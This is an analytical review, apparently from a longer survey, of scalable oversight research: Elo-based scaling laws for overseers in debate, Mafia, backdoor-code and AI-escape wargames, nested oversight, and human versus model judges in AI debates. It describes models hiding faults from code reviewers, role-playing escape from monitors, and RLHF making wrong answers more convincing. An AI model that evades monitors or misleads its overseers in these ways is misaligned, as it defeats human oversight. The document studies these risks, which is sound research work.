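An overseer whose rating equals its opponent's has a 50% chance of winning. The chance rises to 76% with a 200-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead, and falls to 9% when the overseer trails by 400 points.

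Engels and colleagues gave each model two ratings per game, one as the overseer and one as the overseen system, which they call domain Elo. They measured general ability, or general Elo, with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one. If two models differ by 400 points in general Elo, voters should prefer the stronger model's reply about ten times out of eleven.

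They link the two kinds of rating with a line that is flat at both ends:

$$E(g) = \begin{cases} E_1 & \text{if } g \le g_1 \\ E_1 + \alpha\,(g - g_1) & \text{if } g_1 < g < g_2 \\ E_2 & \text{if } g \ge g_2 \end{cases}$$

Here g is a model's general Elo and E(g) is its skill at the game. Below g₁, the model can't play meaningfully, and a little more general ability makes no difference. Above g₂, it already plays as well as the game allows. For example, two perfect tic-tac-toe players always tie, even if one has more general ability. Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises with slope α, so if α is 0.5, another 100 points of general Elo add 50 points of skill. Treating this rise as linear is a deliberate simplification.

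Engels and colleagues tested this shape on a counting game. Two players take turns counting up from 1, saying one to four numbers each time, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying only "1" and then ending their next turns on 6, 11, 16 and 21. Each language model wrote a program to play the game, and the programs played each other. Skill was flat among the weakest models, rose with general Elo, and levelled off once models had found the winning strategy.

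The curve fit the weaker models less well, possibly because Arena ratings partly measure what people like in a chatbot. We know why the curve levels off where it does because the game has a known perfect strategy. Nobody knows one for judging a debate or reviewing a program, so nobody can predict where those curves would flatten.

### The slopes in four games

In Mafia, the overseers are five villagers who play against one mafia member, whose identity they don't know. Each night the mafia member eliminates a villager, and each day the survivors discuss and vote out a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the mafia member before only one villager is left. Debate lasts three rounds, and the overseer is the judge. In the backdoor-code game, one model hides a fault in a program and the overseer reviews the code. In the wargame, one model role-plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional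 company, the overseer role-plays its monitor, and a third model decides what happens.

| Game | Overseer's skill as general Elo rises | Overseen system's skill | Predicted success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises | Rises more slowly | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Rises | Rises faster, from a lower start | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

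(The predictions allow for intermediate overseers where these help. In Engels and colleagues' own post about the work, the overseen system's skill in the wargame also rises, but more slowly than the overseer's.)

In three of the four games, the overseer gains more from general ability than the overseen system does, yet two of those three have success rates below 14%. A steep slope for the overseer helps when both sides improve together, but it also makes an overseer much weaker than its target much worse at the game. Suppose the two sides are equally skilled at the game when both have a general Elo of 1,400, the overseer's slope is 1 and the target's slope is 0. Against that target, an overseer at 1,400 wins half its games, while one at 1,000 is 400 points less skilled at the game and wins 9%.

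Engels and colleagues recommend oversight tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and improves quickly as general capability rises, while its opponent improves slowly. In the backdoor code task, the overseer starts with an advantage, but the slopes favor the opponent. The opponent's slope can also mislead readers about its skill at deception. Stronger models succeeded more often because more of their altered programs worked as the rules required. Among programs that met those rules, the ones from stronger models were no more likely to get past the reviewer.

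### What the debate result measures

In debate, one debater defends the right answer and the other the wrong one, so a stronger model improves both the honest case and the dishonest one. Engels and colleagues expected a flat line for debaters for this reason. The flat line looks like the most encouraging result in the table because it suggests that a judge can keep up with debaters of any strength, but it doesn't measure how well a model could mislead a judge if nobody argued against it or if both debaters cooperated.

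If debate works as its proponents hope, the fitted line should slope downward, because skill should help debaters arguing for the truth more than those arguing for a falsehood. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges modestly more accurate. One version of the scaling paper set slightly negative slopes to zero before making predictions, treating them as noise around a flat line. If debate was one of the games affected, this step would have removed a small real benefit along with the noise.

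The rise in judges' performance with capability is also hard to interpret. The main debate curve comes from TruthfulQA, where a more capable judge might do better because it follows the arguments better, or because it can already recognize a common misconception as false without them. The curve combines both effects, but only the first would help with questions the judge could not answer on its own.

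The curves also depend on the choice of questions. Those for QuALITY and PrOntoQA looked similar to the one for TruthfulQA, but on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, both lines were mostly flat. If a better judge gains a good deal on one set of questions and nothing on another, debate has no single slope to extrapolate. Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each set, so a judge who is right 60% of the time has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Pooling the results from many debaters reduces the noise in each judge's rating, but it doesn't make the 20 questions more representative of the set.

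### Success rates and chance

Debate has the highest figure in the table, 51.7%, mainly because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Engels and colleagues point out that the predicted success rate therefore settles near 50% as the gap widens. A success rate of 51.7% for a single debate would mean that the judge had learned almost nothing.

They also state that random players almost never win the other three games, but this seems wrong for Mafia. If each vote eliminates a random survivor and the game begins at night, five players remain for the first vote, which has a 20% chance of removing the mafia player. If it doesn't, the next night leaves three players, and the second vote has a one in three chance. The villagers therefore win 47% of games, or 38% if the game begins with a day.

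The predicted 13.5% is far below either figure. It is possible, because villagers who listen to a persuasive liar could do worse than villagers who vote at random. But overseers who knew they were this badly outmatched could ignore the discussion and guess. The Elo formula doesn't account for this option, so its predicted success rate falls towards zero as the rating gap grows, even if the rules guarantee a higher rate to a player who guesses.

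### Nested oversight

Nested oversight may let a weak overseer supervise the strongest system indirectly, through a series of intermediate systems. The overseer starts with a system somewhat stronger than itself. If that works, developers trust this system to oversee a stronger one, and repeat the step until they reach the target. Burns and colleagues' bootstrapping for chess has the same structure.

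Engels and colleagues multiply the success rates of the steps, because a failure at any step breaks the chain. With n equal steps and a slope of 1 for both sides, the chance that the whole chain succeeds is

$$p(n) = \left(1 + 10^{(D - G + G/n)/400}\right)^{-n}$$

G is the gap in general Elo between the starting overseer and the target, and D is the target's lead over that overseer in the game itself.

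Take a general gap of 400 and suppose the overseer and the target start level in the game, so D is zero. A single step succeeds 50% of the time. Now add an intermediate system halfway between them:

1. The intermediate system has 200 points less general Elo than the target, so with a slope of 1 it is 200 points worse at evading oversight. The starting overseer leads it by 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time.
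2. The intermediate system becomes the overseer. It is 200 points better at overseeing than the original overseer, so it leads the target by 200 points and also succeeds 76% of the time.

If each of two steps succeeds 76% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%. With four steps that each succeed 85% of the time, the chance that all four succeed is about 52%.

If the target instead starts 400 points ahead in the game, one step succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each overseer trails by 200 points and has a 24% chance, so the chain succeeds only 6% of the time. The table also includes a target that starts 400 points behind:

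| Steps | Level at the start | Target 400 ahead | Target 400 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% | 91% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% | 94% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% | 93% |

Whether intermediate steps help depends on how well an overseer would do against a system of its own general ability. If the overseer and target start out equally good at the game, a system with the overseer's general Elo would be 400 points worse at the game than the overseer, so shorter steps give each overseer a large lead. If the target starts 400 points ahead, that system would be as good as the overseer. No overseer then has better than even odds, however short the steps, and each extra step adds another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case. In games that overwhelmingly favour the overseer, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of general Elo.

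Oddly, the formula also implies that a wider general gap can make oversight easier. If the overseer and target start level but the general gap is 800 instead of 400, four steps succeed 88% of the time. This happens because D stays at zero. If the target has 400 more points of general Elo but no more skill at the game, systems near the overseer's level must be very poor at it, which makes the early steps easy. Real systems would usually become better at the game too, and success in the four fitted games generally fell as the gap widened.

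In Mafia, debate and the wargame, the best number of oversight steps rises with the ability gap, because overseers gain skill faster than the systems they oversee. In backdoor code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, but at larger gaps the overseen systems overtake their overseers and one step is best again. Nested oversight can therefore only extend an advantage the overseer already has at equal ability.

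### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the success rates assumes the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps and acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors compound or shrink.

In the two-step example, the chain would succeed more than 58% of the time if both steps tended to succeed or fail together. This might happen if the method of oversight either works on a whole family of models or fails on all of them. If the second step always succeeded when the first did, the chain would succeed 76% of the time.

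A first step that looks successful could also leave a hidden fault in the intermediate system, making it a worse overseer than its rating suggests. If this lowered the second step's success rate from 76% to 60%, the chain would succeed only 46% of the time, less often than a single step. This seems the more worrying possibility for chains of real systems, where "success" would mean that the overseer had found nothing wrong. Testing it would require running a whole chain with the systems each step actually produces.

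### Beyond the range of the data

Engels and colleagues list models with general Elo ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the widest gap they could test was 274 points, and all the predictions for a gap of 400 are extrapolations. They write in their post that success in their games falls to almost zero at a gap of around 1,000 points, but in the paper they describe debate as levelling off near 50%. Both statements concern gaps more than three times as wide as any in the data.

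The fitted lines cannot show a plateau that begins above a general Elo of 1,377. Suppose an overseer and the system it oversees are equally good at a game at a general Elo of 1,400, with slopes of 1 for the overseer and 0.5 for the system. If both lines continue, then at 1,800 the overseer has gained 400 points and the system 200, so the overseer succeeds 76% of the time. If the overseer's skill instead stops rising at 1,400, the data below 1,400 would be the same, but at 1,800 the overseer would trail by 200 points and succeed 24% of the time.

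Engels and colleagues used a standard statistical criterion to decide whether to fit each set of results with a straight line or a line with a plateau. The criterion favours the straight line unless the data justify the extra complexity. This is sensible for describing the results, but it doesn't show what happens beyond the measured range. For their predictions, they assumed that no curve levels off. The predictions would be too pessimistic if the overseen side's curve levelled off, and too optimistic if the overseer's did.

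General Elo may stop measuring ability where it matters most, among systems whose replies people cannot fully evaluate. Chatbot Arena ratings come from human votes. If both replies to a difficult question are better than the voter can judge, the votes will reflect style or split evenly, and the ratings will not separate a strong system from a far stronger one. A 400-point gap between two chatbots of 2025 therefore need not represent the same difference in ability as a 400-point gap between a person and a superhuman system. Nobody has rated people as overseers on this scale.

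The models were also prompted to play the adversary without being trained for the role. Engels and colleagues could not fine-tune many of them because the developers keep the weights private. They excluded Claude 3.5 Haiku because it refused to play the wargame, but a model that played below its ability would look like a weak adversary. Training can quickly change adversarial performance, as the experiments on judge hacking showed, and it might change the slope as well as the starting level. If stronger models learned to exploit a judge faster, the flat debate line could start to rise.

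Elo ratings also assume that one number per role is enough to predict every pairing. In the earlier debates on grade-school mathematics, judges tended to side with debaters from their own model family. A rating cannot represent this because it gives a judge the same skill against related and unrelated debaters. Developers who use one generation of a model to oversee the next would nearly always pair judges and debaters from the same family.

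### Using the curves to estimate risk

Engels and colleagues hope that similar curves for more realistic tasks could one day estimate the chance of losing control of a superintelligent system. They call this chance the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, who, according to an apocryphal story, estimated the risk that the first nuclear test would ignite the atmosphere. If oversight has to succeed repeatedly and any failure is permanent, each attempt needs a very high success rate. With an independent 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of 69 successes in a row is about 50%.

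Estimating a risk that small would require far more precision than these games provide. A lead of 800 points corresponds to a 99% success rate, but over a long extrapolation, a modest error in the slope of either rating could narrow that lead by 200 points and raise the failure rate from 1% to about 3%. The curves are more useful for comparing tasks. As the same models improve, the overseer's advantage can grow in one game and shrink in another, so a good result on one task doesn't show that oversight works in general.

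*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* has had some influence on later work, but citations don't test its curves. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites it as background and takes a complementary approach, a protocol with formal guarantees for AI agents in deployment. The protocol uses conformal methods, which typically use cases with known outcomes to set a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen limit. Such methods avoid predicting a new system's behaviour from its general Elo, but they usually need calibration cases that resemble the new ones, which may not exist for a system far more capable than its supervisors.

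## Experiments with human judges

Human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect. Carro and colleagues gathered 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from language models. Cost is one reason most of the experiments on code and mathematics, and all the training runs, used a model as the judge. But a small model differs from a person in ways that have little to do with ability. The answer may have been in its training data, or it may favour whichever argument comes first. A person gets tired, has prior beliefs and may trust the AI's judgement over her own. Results with model judges could therefore underestimate or overestimate how well people would judge.

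### People with a chatbot

In an influential early study that did not use debate, Bowman and colleagues gave people difficult multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was often wrong, which they could question however they liked. One task used exam questions from MMLU, many on specialised subjects. The other used QuALITY with a five-minute limit, which is too short to read the story. With the chatbot, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and up to 36 points higher than they did without it.

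These results come from only eight people, four for each task, who answered 100 questions each. The researchers hired five per task but excluded one from each group who did much better unaided than the others (84% compared with 57% on MMLU), because sandwiching needs participants who are weaker than the model.

Bowman and colleagues suggested that people had succeeded by cross-examining the chatbot. But when Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*, they found that people who ended with the right answer on MMLU had taken fewer turns on average (4.5) than those who ended with the wrong one (5.6). People did best on MMLU when they asked the chatbot nothing. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

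Harder questions probably lead to longer conversations, so these figures don't show that cross-examination did any harm. But they fit a much simpler strategy, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the chatbot's answer to the rest. Suppose a person answers a share k of the questions herself and gets a share a of those right, while the model gets a share m of every kind of question right. Her lead over the model is

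$$\underbrace{ka + (1-k)m}_{\text{person with model}} - \underbrace{m}_{\text{model alone}} = k(a-m)$$

Suppose a judge answers 30% of the questions herself, with 90% accuracy, and accepts the model's answers on the rest. If the model is right 60% of the time, together they score 69%, nine points better than the model alone, even though she hasn't evaluated any of its answers. Once the model is right 90% of the time, she no longer improves the score, and at 95% her answers lower it. The strategy works only while people can answer some questions more accurately than the model, and it never catches an error on a question they couldn't have answered themselves.

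### Law, surgery and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions where people had little knowledge to contribute. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine (mostly surgery) and Lojban, a constructed language. A longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), gives the details.

In the smaller experiment, 192 people answered four two-option questions each. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, got exactly three of every four right. People were right 55% of the time before they talked to the model and 69% afterwards, significantly worse than the model's 75%. Another group first read arguments for both answers, like a debate with one speech per side. They scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score.

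The arguments did help people on the questions that the model had got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that model judges in open debate caught more of the strong model's errors. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, however, the arguments did not make people noticeably worse at accepting the model's correct answers.

Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 cases where the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer in conversation and stuck to it. In 40, people caught contradictions in its replies or combined information from several of them. Looking for contradictions would not expose a model that lied consistently.

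The larger experiment gave people more time and let them use the web. In it, 106 freelancers each read GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, knowing that its answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written for each answer. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Anyone who accepted every answer without research would have scored 75%.

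On average, participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. One participant reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right. But 20 minutes of searching often failed to expose an error, so finding nothing was weak evidence that the answer was correct. The searches failed partly because GPT-4's suggestions were poor. For the answers it got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would point a layperson in a useful direction.

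Ten more people used only the web and saw no AI answer. They averaged 73%, and two of them scored higher than any of the 106 people who had seen one. The group is too small to show that the AI answers held people back, but its results give no sign that the answers helped.

This matters for debate because a judge often knows which answer the system favours. For example, when a critic attacks a program that a model proposed, the judge can tell that the model favours the program. Recchia and colleagues warn that a judge who expects the model to be right is effectively in a consultancy before any debate begins. They also knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which an oversight protocol had beaten open consultancy.

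### Debates about ten technologies

Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate can change a person's mind when she starts with a false belief. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers, images of black holes and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). For each topic, they wrote one true and one false general statement, and ten pairs of more specific ones. In the false account of supersonic flight, nobody has managed to build an aircraft that reliably flies faster than sound. One of the specific pairs is about American policy in the 1970s:

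- The United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market (true).
- The United States paid for exploratory research and later concluded that supersonic passenger flight was not viable (false).

Each participant chose a general statement, then a specific one, and gave her confidence in the second choice. She then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the specific question again. In the debate about supersonic flight, one side pointed out that Concorde entered service in 1976, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't really exist. Participants could not look anything up. In consultancy, they questioned a single copy of Claude, which argued for either the true or the false statement.

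The researchers wanted about half of each group to start with the false general belief. The groups were already fairly balanced, and where one was not, the researchers removed randomly chosen responses from the larger side.

### From 41.3% to 57.6%

Of the 507 participants, 92 took part in the main debate condition. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). Another 80 participants took part in consultancy, and their accuracy showed no real change (51.3% to 48.8%).

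The final figure for debate, 53 right answers out of 92, is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about 9% of the time. The result is significant because it compares people's final answers with their earlier ones, which were worse than guessing.

The balanced design explains part of that low start. People who held the true general belief were right 61.7% of the time before the debate and 70.2% after it, while those who held the false one went from 20.0% to 44.4%. The overall figure of 57.6% after the debate averages the two groups, so it depends on how many people are in each. With the same accuracy within each group, it would be about 65% if four-fifths of the judges had started with the true belief, and about 50% if only one-fifth had.

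Balance is only part of the explanation, because the other groups were also balanced and all started between 50% and 52%. The main debate group happened to start about ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Two more groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before moving to a discussion. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about ten points is probably a better estimate than the headline figure of sixteen, and 58.6% is clearly above chance with that many people.

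The best evidence that debate favoured the truth is who changed their minds. These counts follow from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report:

| What people read | Right at first, then changed | Wrong at first, then changed |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, main group | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 7 of 66 | 21 of 61 |
| Debate, before a discussion with two models | 14 of 53 | 18 of 52 |
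| Consultancy | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

In the first two debate groups, people who were wrong were more than three times as likely to change their answers as people who were right. The third group showed a much weaker version of this pattern, for no obvious reason. In consultancy, where people heard from a lone advocate, those who were wrong changed about as often as those who were right, as they would have if they had merely guessed again.

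Consultancy also made people more confident than debate did. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, but their accuracy did not improve. Confidence was a better predictor of accuracy after debates. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, so a developer could improve overall accuracy by discarding less confident verdicts.

### What helped the honest debater

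People could tell who was right even though neither debater had verified quotations to offer. It probably helped that both debaters had to keep every argument consistent with their side's general statement, a rule Carro and colleagues introduced to stop two models that tend to be honest from drifting into agreement. The dishonest debater therefore had to deny that working supersonic airliners existed, even though many people have heard of Concorde. It could not admit that Concorde flew and lie only about the ban.

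The questions were also simple in structure, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. They are hard only for someone who doesn't know the facts, which a debater can supply in a sentence. As with QuALITY, debaters therefore differed from judges mainly in what information they had. No outside experts checked the statements, and at least one is disputable, because whether bioprinting has produced "human organs" depends on what counts as an organ.

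The larger commercial models in the study answered the same questions correctly 84% to 93% of the time without debate, so people would have done much better accepting a direct answer from any of them than reading a debate. This is not a reason to drop debate, which is meant for systems whose direct answers nobody can trust. The experiment also does not show that debate beats open consultancy with human judges, because its consultants were assigned which side to argue.

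### Votes and discussions

Carro and colleagues also combined human verdicts by sorting 216 existing judges into 72 groups of three who had read debates on the same claim. With a simple majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are significant, but the two final scores differ by only two groups out of 72.

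Voting itself raised accuracy by only a few percentage points. If three judges are each right 58.6% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority will be right about 63% of the time, almost exactly the accuracy of the simple vote. Voting also didn't overcome a shared false belief. Groups in which most members had started with the false general statement reached the right verdict 41.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for other groups.

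Discussing the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes did not make people more accurate. They were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterwards, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In a mixed version, each person exchanged messages with two language models without being told they were models. The people's accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within what chance could produce.

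### The same debates with model judges

Carro and colleagues gave the debates to eight language models as well. With no instructions about what to believe, the models scored as follows:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
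| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The paper's title says that people correct their judgments through debate and weaker models do not. This is true of the changes in their scores, but most of these models still finished well ahead of the people. The models already knew most of the facts, so they had little to learn from a debate and could mainly be misled by it.

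The three small models did badly because their answers depended on the order of the arguments, which has little to do with debate. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect in the tests with assigned beliefs.

To make the models more comparable with people, the researchers wrote a general belief into each model's instructions, true in half the runs and false in the other half:

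| Judge | True belief, before and after | False belief, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People (main debate group) | 61.7%, 70.2% | 20.0%, 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4%, 93.4% | 13.1%, 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4%, 99.5% | 16.7%, 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9%, 94.9% | 17.7%, 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0%, 100% | 6.1%, 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0%, 100% | 3.5%, 20.2% |

No model recovered from a false belief as well as people did, and two became more wrong. This is the study's strongest evidence that models and people respond differently to debate. But the people really held their beliefs, while the models were told to answer from an assigned point of view and to change it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. As Carro and colleagues point out, a model that keeps denying that quantum computers exist may simply be following the first instruction.

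Model judges on panels often conformed to the majority. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, judges in the minority gave up their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for judges in the majority. Accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, though much of that drop could come from the scoring, which counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong. In panels of identical models, minority judges gave in somewhat more often when their answer was correct than when it was wrong, but the reverse was true in panels that mixed models and personas.

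### Where people and models agree

A lone consultant swayed both human and AI judges, toward the right answer or the wrong one. Under consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when it had the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% when it had the false one. Discussion among similar judges did not help with either kind of judge, and voting did not correct a false belief they shared.

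Human and model judges differed more clearly in confidence. Confident people were more often right, whereas the models' confidence mostly reflected the belief assigned in their instructions. When that belief was false, models were less confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. Discarding hesitant verdicts would therefore improve accuracy with people but could reduce it with models, although the assigned beliefs may again be the cause of this difference.

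Carro and colleagues think that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would explain why debate helped their human judges, and why it helped Khan and colleagues' model judges on QuALITY. It would also mean that people and models differed in these experiments mainly in what they already knew. A fair comparison would need questions whose answers neither kind of judge has seen.

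The model results loosely fit the idea that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is intermediate, since GPT-5.2 did better with debate and the small models did worse. The human results fit it less well, because Carro and colleagues presume that the gap between human judges and the debater is the largest of all.

### Contested claims and trained persuasion

Carro and colleagues describe a closely related 2025 study by Rahman and colleagues, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. It used claims about COVID-19 and climate change, on which people hold stronger views than on exascale computing, and sorted judges into mainstream and sceptical groups. People gained less from debate in that study, though they started from higher accuracy. Model judges with assigned personas did better than both people and models without personas, whereas Carro and colleagues' models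 with assigned beliefs came close to human accuracy. The way researchers give a model its beliefs therefore seems to affect whether it looks like a good substitute for a person.

None of Carro and colleagues' debates used a model trained to persuade human judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) reported that training on human approval made a model's wrong answers and faulty code more convincing to people. The later re-examination of that work disputes the result for reading questions but does not cover the code. Carro and colleagues also fixed in advance the statements their debaters argued for, so the debaters could not search for the claims on which people are easiest to fool. The results with human judges therefore describe average claims and debaters that were not trained to persuade people.

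## Experiments that would test scaling

Researchers have tested mostly small gaps between models on code, puzzles and mathematics. The table gives the share of problems each model solves alone. The first five pairs come from Elasky and colleagues. The last, from Kenton and colleagues, is a debate-trained proposer and its judge.

| Task | Stronger system | Judge | Stronger system solves | Judge solves | Lead in points |
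|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 |
| Competition mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class, at its peak | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 66.7% | 8.0 |

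In every row, the two models differ by a size class, a step in version number, or both. Results from such pairs are useful to a developer who plans to use each generation to judge the next, but they provide little evidence about a supervisor several generations behind.

The two large leads are both on ARC-AGI-2 and may be specific to it. Opus 4.6 solves twice as many of its puzzles as Opus 4.5, but that doesn't show it is twice as capable in general. Solve rates also can't exceed 100%, so a judge that solves 65% of programming problems can trail by at most 35 points, however much better the other system is. To claim a wide gap, researchers would need to show it on several tasks and measure how well each model checks solutions, in addition to how well it writes them.

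### A score that keeps its meaning as systems improve

Most debate experiments report how often the judge reaches the right verdict. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that this is the wrong way to compare protocols. It describes a hypothetical protocol, OpenTrust, in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. In the paper's experiments, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which answer to defend on grade-school mathematics problems, it chose the right one more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore score above 90% on these problems with no oversight, and its score would rise as models got better at the task.

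They propose the agent score difference (ASD), which compares what a system gains by arguing for the truth with what it gains by arguing for a falsehood:

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_\top - \log p_\bot$$

Here $p_\top$ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after the system argues for it, and $p_\bot$ is the probability she assigns to the false answer after the system argues for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29, so the system does better by being honest. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero.

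The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. They must add up to 1 in a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever side the system is on. In that case the ASD measures the same thing as the judge's score. The new measure therefore changes the results for consultancy and other one-sided baselines more than those for debate.

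Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried it on 100 grade-school problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and Claude and DeepSeek models debated, some of them with a calculator. Their variant of the score equals twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it ranges from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | ASD |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
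| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate improved only modestly on the judge's unaided opinion, while letting the judge question a lone consultant greatly increased the reward for lying. In debate, more persuasive systems had a higher agent score difference (ASD), which measures how much a protocol favors honesty over deception. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take this as a sign that debate may keep rewarding honesty as models improve, but the evidence is thin because it comes from five configurations of three models on school mathematics.

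The ASD depends on models lying competently when told to. An average ASD can also obscure the questions on which lying scores higher than honesty, and a model in training would learn to exploit those questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the worst cases as well. A scaling experiment could do this by reporting the share of questions with a negative ASD at each gap.

### Weakening the judge one step at a time

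The cleanest way to isolate the effect of the capability gap between debaters and judge is to change only the judge, keeping the same thousand programming problems and saved debates. The judges could be six or more models from one family, ranging from one almost as capable as the debaters to one that solves very few problems. Each would see every solution on its own, with its author's defence, and with a critique. Researchers would compare macro-F1 across these three conditions and separately score the cases where the critic is wrong, since a judge can't get those right by copying the critic.

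Rerunning the same debates with different judges takes little compute, since only the verdicts need to be regenerated. Elasky and colleagues gave the debates of their large Qwen pair to a stronger judge. They tried a second swap with their small pair, but the new judge, Qwen3.5-4B, got stuck repeating itself so often that they left out the results. A sweep across judges has to count such failures separately so that they aren't mistaken for evidence against debate.

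Elasky and colleagues report that debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of capability. That alone would be only weak evidence against debate, because any judge has to be able to follow the argument. It would be much worse if the threshold rose as the debaters got stronger, because people's ability to judge is roughly fixed and the threshold would eventually exceed it. Testing this requires a second sweep that keeps the judges the same and uses progressively stronger debaters.

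The best protocol may also change with the capability gap between the debaters and the judge. Jiang and colleagues kept the same two debaters and varied the judge. Their cooperative protocol beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger ones. They suggest that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed answer than to decide between two sophisticated opponents.

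### Judges from another family

Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and proposer have similar architectures and training data, and that a gap between people and superhuman systems could produce different kinds of failure. Researchers could test how much this similarity matters by taking debaters and judges from the same two model families and running all four combinations on one set of programs. They would first choose judges that grade the programs equally well without help, so that the judges differ only in family.

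If debate's gain disappeared when the judge was unrelated to the debaters, the gain would probably not carry over to human judges. If related judges instead accepted more wrong programs than unrelated ones, current results would understate debate's benefit. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues paired Claude and DeepSeek debaters with an OpenAI judge, but they had no related judge for comparison.

People differ more from AI debaters than any other judges do. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project that asked people with no programming experience which of two outputs a given function would produce, and let them read debates or question a single AI advocate. The gap between these judges and the debaters is much wider than in any programming pair in the table. The team dropped the project in that form after two pilots, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus argued too poorly for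 wrong answers on easy questions. Researchers could retry the design with newer models that write their own programs, so that the wrong answers are mistakes the models actually make.

### Training well beyond the peak

In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through training. To see whether the players were still learning, the researchers matched proposers and critics saved at slightly different points in the run. After the 40% mark, the win rates changed little, and the two sides did not appear to be cycling through strategies. This is good evidence that the players had largely stopped learning, but only for a run of that length.

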